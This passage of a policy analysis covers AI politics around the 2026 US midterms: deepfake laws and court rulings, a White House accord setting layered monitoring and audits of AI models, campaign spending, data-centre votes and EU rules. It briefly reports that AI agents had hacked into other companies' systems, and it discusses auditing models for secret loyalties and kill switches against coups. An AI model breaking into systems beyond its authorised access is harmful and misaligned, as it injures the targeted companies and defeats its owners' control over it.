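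Supporters of laws on election deepfakes emphasize the threat. Public Citizen, a consumer group that backs the laws, warns in its *Tracker* that a fake released hours before a vote could change the result. The Brennan Center's *States Take the Lead in Regulating AI in Elections* (2024) found that legislators were very focused on deepfakes of themselves and less concerned with other harms AI might do to democracy.

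In Louisiana, an ad with a fabricated confession to bribery can keep running as long as it carries a clear warning. The law does not cover candidates for federal office, so a fake of someone running for Congress needs no warning. In Maryland a label is no defence, but prosecutors have to show that the person acted knowingly or recklessly, and that the fake harmed a voter or was intended to, though the law does not define harm.

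Maryland's law also addresses false information about voting procedures, a more direct threat to voting. The state's top election administrator must publicly correct it and can ask a court to have it removed, but cannot sue the online services that host other people's posts. This could help against a fake call like the one in New Hampshire, which aimed to keep people at home without using a deepfake of a rival.

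### Free speech and the limits of labels

Courts have overturned deepfake laws in California and Hawaii because the laws had no exemption for satire, according to Wiley's alert. According to NCSL, the court in the California case accepted that the state had a compelling interest in protecting elections but found the law too broad.

Montana's law on political deepfakes exempts satire, but in September 2026 the federal judge Susan Watters found that it probably discriminates by viewpoint. She reasoned that the law defines a deepfake partly by the intent to injure a candidate's reputation, so that part of the definition covers a damaging fake but not a flattering one that is equally false. PJ Media's *Montana Wanted to Stop AI Lies* (2026), an opinion column, argues that a law aimed only at deception would have raised a different constitutional question. The ruling protects only the conservative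 group that sued, which had mailed altered pictures of candidates holding pride flags, according to Yellowstone Public Radio's *Judge rules against enforcing AI labeling in political mailer lawsuit* (2026). The social media company X is challenging Minnesota's deepfake ban, and in late September the state was still asking the court to dismiss the case (Rothauser, 2026, *Minn. AG Says X Lacks Standing To Challenge Deepfake Law*).

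These rulings make deepfake laws harder to write, but they also protect criticism of officials, which a democracy needs. If officials could prosecute people for damaging images of candidates, incumbents would be the most likely to use that power against their critics.

So far the laws have had little visible effect on campaigns. Travis Ridout of the Wesleyan Media Project compared his list of AI-made ads with NCSL's list of laws. In states that regulate such ads, 29 percent of them disclosed the use of AI, compared with 32 percent in other states, according to Boston 25 News' *AI ads are popular in the 2026 midterms* (2026). Some of the unlabelled ads were probably legal, because they ran before a law took effect or used AI in a way it doesn't cover. In one disputed case, New York Democrats filed a complaint about a Republican candidate's ad that showed an AI-made Governor Kathy Hochul without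 mentioning AI, although state law requires disclosure.

Labels may also do less than legislators hope, even when campaigns use them. The Kansas Press Association article describes two experiments with 7,579 Americans, in which warnings on misleading AI images made people less likely to believe the claims. Warnings that said only that AI had made the image, the kind most state laws require, barely changed people's willingness to share it.

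### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI in general, and an order of the same day told agencies to use it wherever the law allows. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes the four layers of control that the companies accepted:

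1. The company monitors its models during training and use, especially for dangers involving hacking and biological or chemical weapons, and makes sure they don't break into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works.
3. An outside auditor or evaluator checks it again.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and sees that problems are fixed.

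The accord is one page long and has no legal force, though it allows for its measures to become law later. Trump called it "morally binding", according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting but did not sign. Their companies are two of the three that control most of the world's AI computing capacity.

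Reuters reported that the White House said on 3 December that the six companies had agreed to set up their safety teams and hire their auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. The accord names no common auditor or single testing method, so a great deal depends on those standards.

The accord's framing combines threat and benefit. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The threat is that an AI system does damage its owner didn't intend, and the accord followed reports that AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had hacked into other companies. The accord doesn't mention elections or surveillance.

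Still, the accord creates some of the mechanisms that Forethought recommends for preventing coups. An outside auditor who can examine a model for dangerous abilities could also look for a secret loyalty, if the standards required it and the company gave enough access. But the accord puts limits only on companies, not on a head of government.

### Campaign money

Super PACs belonging to three kinds of AI group spent a total of $72.3 million on the midterms, according to *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026), which took its figures from a tracker run by the newsletter Transformer. Super PACs can spend without limit on elections but may not coordinate with candidates.

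The pro-industry groups spent $27.9 million. The largest network, Leading the Future, has funders including the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It says that AI will bring abundance, that regulation would help China, and that one federal law should replace the states' rules. Anthropic gave $40 million to the nonprofit behind the network's main opponent, Public First, which warns that advanced AI could be catastrophic and wants binding rules. A third kind of group, which Gage calls AI populists, includes teachers' unions, Democratic donors and AI workers, and focuses on who controls AI rather than on the technology itself. Public First's side and the populists together spent $44.4 million.

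Leading the Future lost all three of the competitive general-election races it entered. All ten candidates whom the populists campaigned against also lost, but nine were Republicans in a year when Democrats gained more than 40 House seats, so these candidates could have lost without the populists' spending. Public First's results also suggest that the swing toward Democrats mattered more than the campaigning. It backed candidates from both parties with the same message about safety, and the Democrats won while most of the Republicans lost.

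Money may have mattered more in the primaries, where the voters all lean towards one party and few know the candidates. The two biggest networks spent $50.7 million on primaries and put only 5 percent of their direct spending into contested general-election races, according to an analysis in *The Intercept* (reported in HR NEWS, 2026, *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms*). Industry money helped defeat Alex Bores, a New York legislator, in a House primary (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026, *Dems made Big Tech a foil*).

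Candidates and parties also took up the subject. Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026) found Democratic ads about holding technology companies accountable in 136 federal and governors' races, at an estimated cost of $60 million. Most of these ads tied the companies to the cost of living or to corruption in Washington. It found only two ads from 2020 to 2024 that mentioned Big Tech. Tech Oversight campaigns against the industry and wants Democrats to keep running such ads, which gives it a reason to count generously.

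### How much did voters care?

In an NBC exit poll that Gage cites, 56 percent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. But Brent Buchanan, a Republican pollster, found that AI ranked last among people's reasons for their votes, at 1 percent, according to Mills (2026) in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*.

Both figures can be right if the questions differed, as they appear to have. For example, a voter who cares most about prices but also dislikes a nearby data centre could rate AI a major factor and still name prices as the reason for their vote. The 56 percent would then be the share of people who considered AI a major factor, and the 1 percent the share who put it first. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, agrees that AI did not decide people's votes except in some local contests.

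Opponents of development won 40 of 41 local votes on data centres. Voters approved 27 measures that restricted data centres or expressed opposition to them, and rejected 13 that would have helped developers. Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, told a *Newsweek* webinar that Democratic and Republican areas voted in much the same way.

This was the clearest result of the year, though it had little to do with concern about democracy. People complained about electricity bills, water and the environment, and some in Buchanan's focus groups wondered whether the data centers would expand surveillance. Whatever residents' motives, the votes gave them some of the leverage over AI companies that gradual disempowerment would take away.

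### A lawsuit and a foundation fund

On 12 November, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and the AI division of Musk's SpaceX in San Francisco. They want the court to block further development of the most advanced models, according to Claims Journal. The suit relies on California's laws against unfair business practices and cites company leaders' own warnings that the technology could threaten humanity. Public Citizen presents deepfakes as a threat to democracy, but it presents frontier models as a threat to human survival, which supports a much more drastic remedy. However, the nonprofits are asking a judge to use consumer law to settle a question that Congress has not settled.

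Philanthropists have paid more attention to AI's benefits for democracy than legislators have. In October 2025, Humanity AI, a coalition of ten American foundations including MacArthur and Ford, announced that it would spend $500 million over five years. It says the money is meant to give people a say in AI's future. Its five subjects are democracy, education, culture, work and security. An even split would give democracy about $20 million a year, less than half of what the pro-safety and populist groups spent on the 2026 elections.

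| Action | Threat or benefit | Backers' framing | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| State deepfake laws | Voters deceived by fakes | Threat to elections | 31 states by June; courts limited several laws |
| White House Accord | AI that hacks or helps make weapons | Safety that lets development continue | Voluntary; auditors due by 31 December |
| Pro-industry campaign groups | Prosperity; losing to China | Abundance under one light federal law | $27.9 million; lost the competitive general-election races |
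| Pro-safety and populist groups | Catastrophe; corporate power | Binding rules; who controls AI | $44.4 million; most favoured Democrats won |
| Data-centre votes | Bills, water, land | Protection of local residents | Industry lost 40 of 41 |
| Lawsuit | Threat to humanity | Companies' own warnings | Filed 12 November |
| Humanity AI | Both, for democracy and four other subjects | A say for the public | $500 million over five years |

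### Concentrated power and public money

Concern about concentrated power influenced the campaign much more than it influenced the law. It was the core of the populists' message, and some conservatives shared it. McHugh, Sutton and colleagues report in *Big Tech goes down with GOP* that Daniel Cochrane, of the Institute for Family Studies, said after the election that Americans reject "the alliance of Big AI and Big Government". nonplus estimates that an elected leader allied with a leading AI company is one of the two largest routes to extreme concentration of power. Cochrane was probably thinking of lobbying and favours, which are far less extreme than a coup, but a rule against them could also make a coup harder.

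Congress may now examine the administration's relationship with AI companies. In its alert *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026), WilmerHale, a law firm that advises companies, expects the new Democratic majorities to investigate how the Pentagon uses AI in military planning and what limits apply. It also expects questions about AI companies' gifts to the administration, including donations towards the White House ballroom. Such hearings could reveal what military AI systems are allowed to do and whose orders they follow. In the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, these matters became public only because the company refused a contract term.

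The law firm WilmerHale expects bills on the safety of frontier models, incident reporting, children's use of chatbots, algorithmic pricing, job losses, data-centre costs and exports of AI chips. It also expects "kill switch" requirements, which might help prevent a coup or make one easier. If several independent bodies could each switch off military AI, a plotter would have to win over all of them. But a president with sole control of the switch could disable any system that refused an illegal order.

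Even popular bills may fail, because most laws need 60 votes in the Senate and the president's signature, and WilmerHale counts 55 Democratic senators. Hashim expects the election to make Republicans and AI companies more willing to compromise, and thinks a bill requiring tests and approval of the most powerful models could pass early in 2027. National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* (2026) is more doubtful and rates children's online safety and limits on chip exports, which both parties support, as the most likely to pass.

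None of the federal measures funds AI for consultation or deliberation. The nearest American example is probably Engaged California, a state programme for online discussion that drew on Taiwan's experience. It began in 2025, and its first topic was recovery from the Los Angeles wildfires. It is mainly meant to get residents talking, and AI is at most an aid. In Japan, public subsidies for political parties help pay for Team Mirai's tools.

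### The European Union

The European Union regulates fakes and also attempts to influence voters. Its AI Act classes AI systems as "high-risk" if they are intended to influence an election, a referendum or how people vote. Developers of such systems have to manage risks, keep records and allow for human oversight. The category excludes software that only helps a campaign with logistics. Because the category depends on intended use, it would include a campaign's persuasion chatbot but probably not a general assistant that gives someone the wrong registration deadline.

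The high-risk rules were originally due to apply from August 2026. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and by spring 2026 the European Parliament and the member states' governments had both backed 2 December 2027 as the new date. A separate regulation has required labels on political advertising since October 2025, and the AI Act's duty to disclose deepfakes applies from August 2026.

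The European Democracy Shield, which the European Commission presented in November 2025, is a plan rather than a law. It mainly addresses foreign manipulation of information and proposes a European Centre for Democratic Resilience, where governments can share warnings. Like the American deepfake laws, it focuses on the deception of voters. The EU's AI Act exempts military and national security uses, the uses that would matter most in a coup.

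### Did framing drive the policy?

The deepfake laws are the best evidence for the claim that threat framing shapes policy. Ballotpedia's *Deepfake policy in the United States* counted 28 states with such laws in January 2026, and NCSL counted 31 in June. Most of these states acted in 2024 or later, when warnings about AI and elections were at their height, although researchers found little sign that fakes had changed any national result. But legislators who feared being targeted by a fake would have had a reason to act even without public alarm. Requiring a label also costs the state almost nothing, and few voters would object to it.

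Local costs explain the data-centre votes more simply than fear of AI does. Lobbying better explains the executive branch's actions. In December 2025, Trump ordered his administration to sue states that regulate AI and to withhold money from them. *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge* (Sanders and Schneier, 2026) calls this a win for industry lobbyists. Rivalry with China gave the policy a public justification. *The Coming AI Backlash*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, calls it strategically risky that Americans dislike the technology their country's competitiveness most depends on.

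The accord is harder to explain. The hacking incidents account for its wording, under which companies should keep their models out of other people's systems, but some agreement was likely even without them. An order in June had already called for a voluntary framework with the developers of frontier models, according to Jones Walker's *AI After The Midterms, Or "What Divided Government Changes For Companies"* (2026).

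Concern about jobs shows that alarm alone is not enough to produce policy. Both parties campaigned on the issue, and Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns, met young union members in Michigan who were afraid for their careers. But when the *Newsweek* moderator asked him how policymakers could respond, he acknowledged that nobody had a robust set of answers. Deepfakes had a ready remedy, and towns can refuse data centres. Concentration of power, like job loss, is harder to address, since Forethought's safeguards are technical, mostly untested and hard to turn into a slogan.

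Researchers could test these explanations with evidence that mostly exists already. If public alarm drove the deepfake laws, states where the local press covered the subject heavily should have acted first. If politicians were protecting themselves, laws should have followed fakes of the state's own politicians. For data centres, researchers could compare the vote in each place with the recent rise in its electricity bills. If support for restrictions was just as strong where bills had hardly risen, that would suggest a wider distrust of AI. The comparison would have to allow for places that may never have held a vote because nobody objected.

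Campaigns have better evidence of what persuades voters but rarely publish it. As Tech Oversight points out, they test messages on voters before paying to broadcast them, so they know whether an ad about electricity bills persuades more people than one about billionaires buying influence. The new Congress will provide more evidence, because the same members will vote on several kinds of AI bill. If members from districts where electricity bills have risen steeply support limits on data centres but oppose safety tests for AI models, that would suggest they are responding to local costs rather than alarm about AI.
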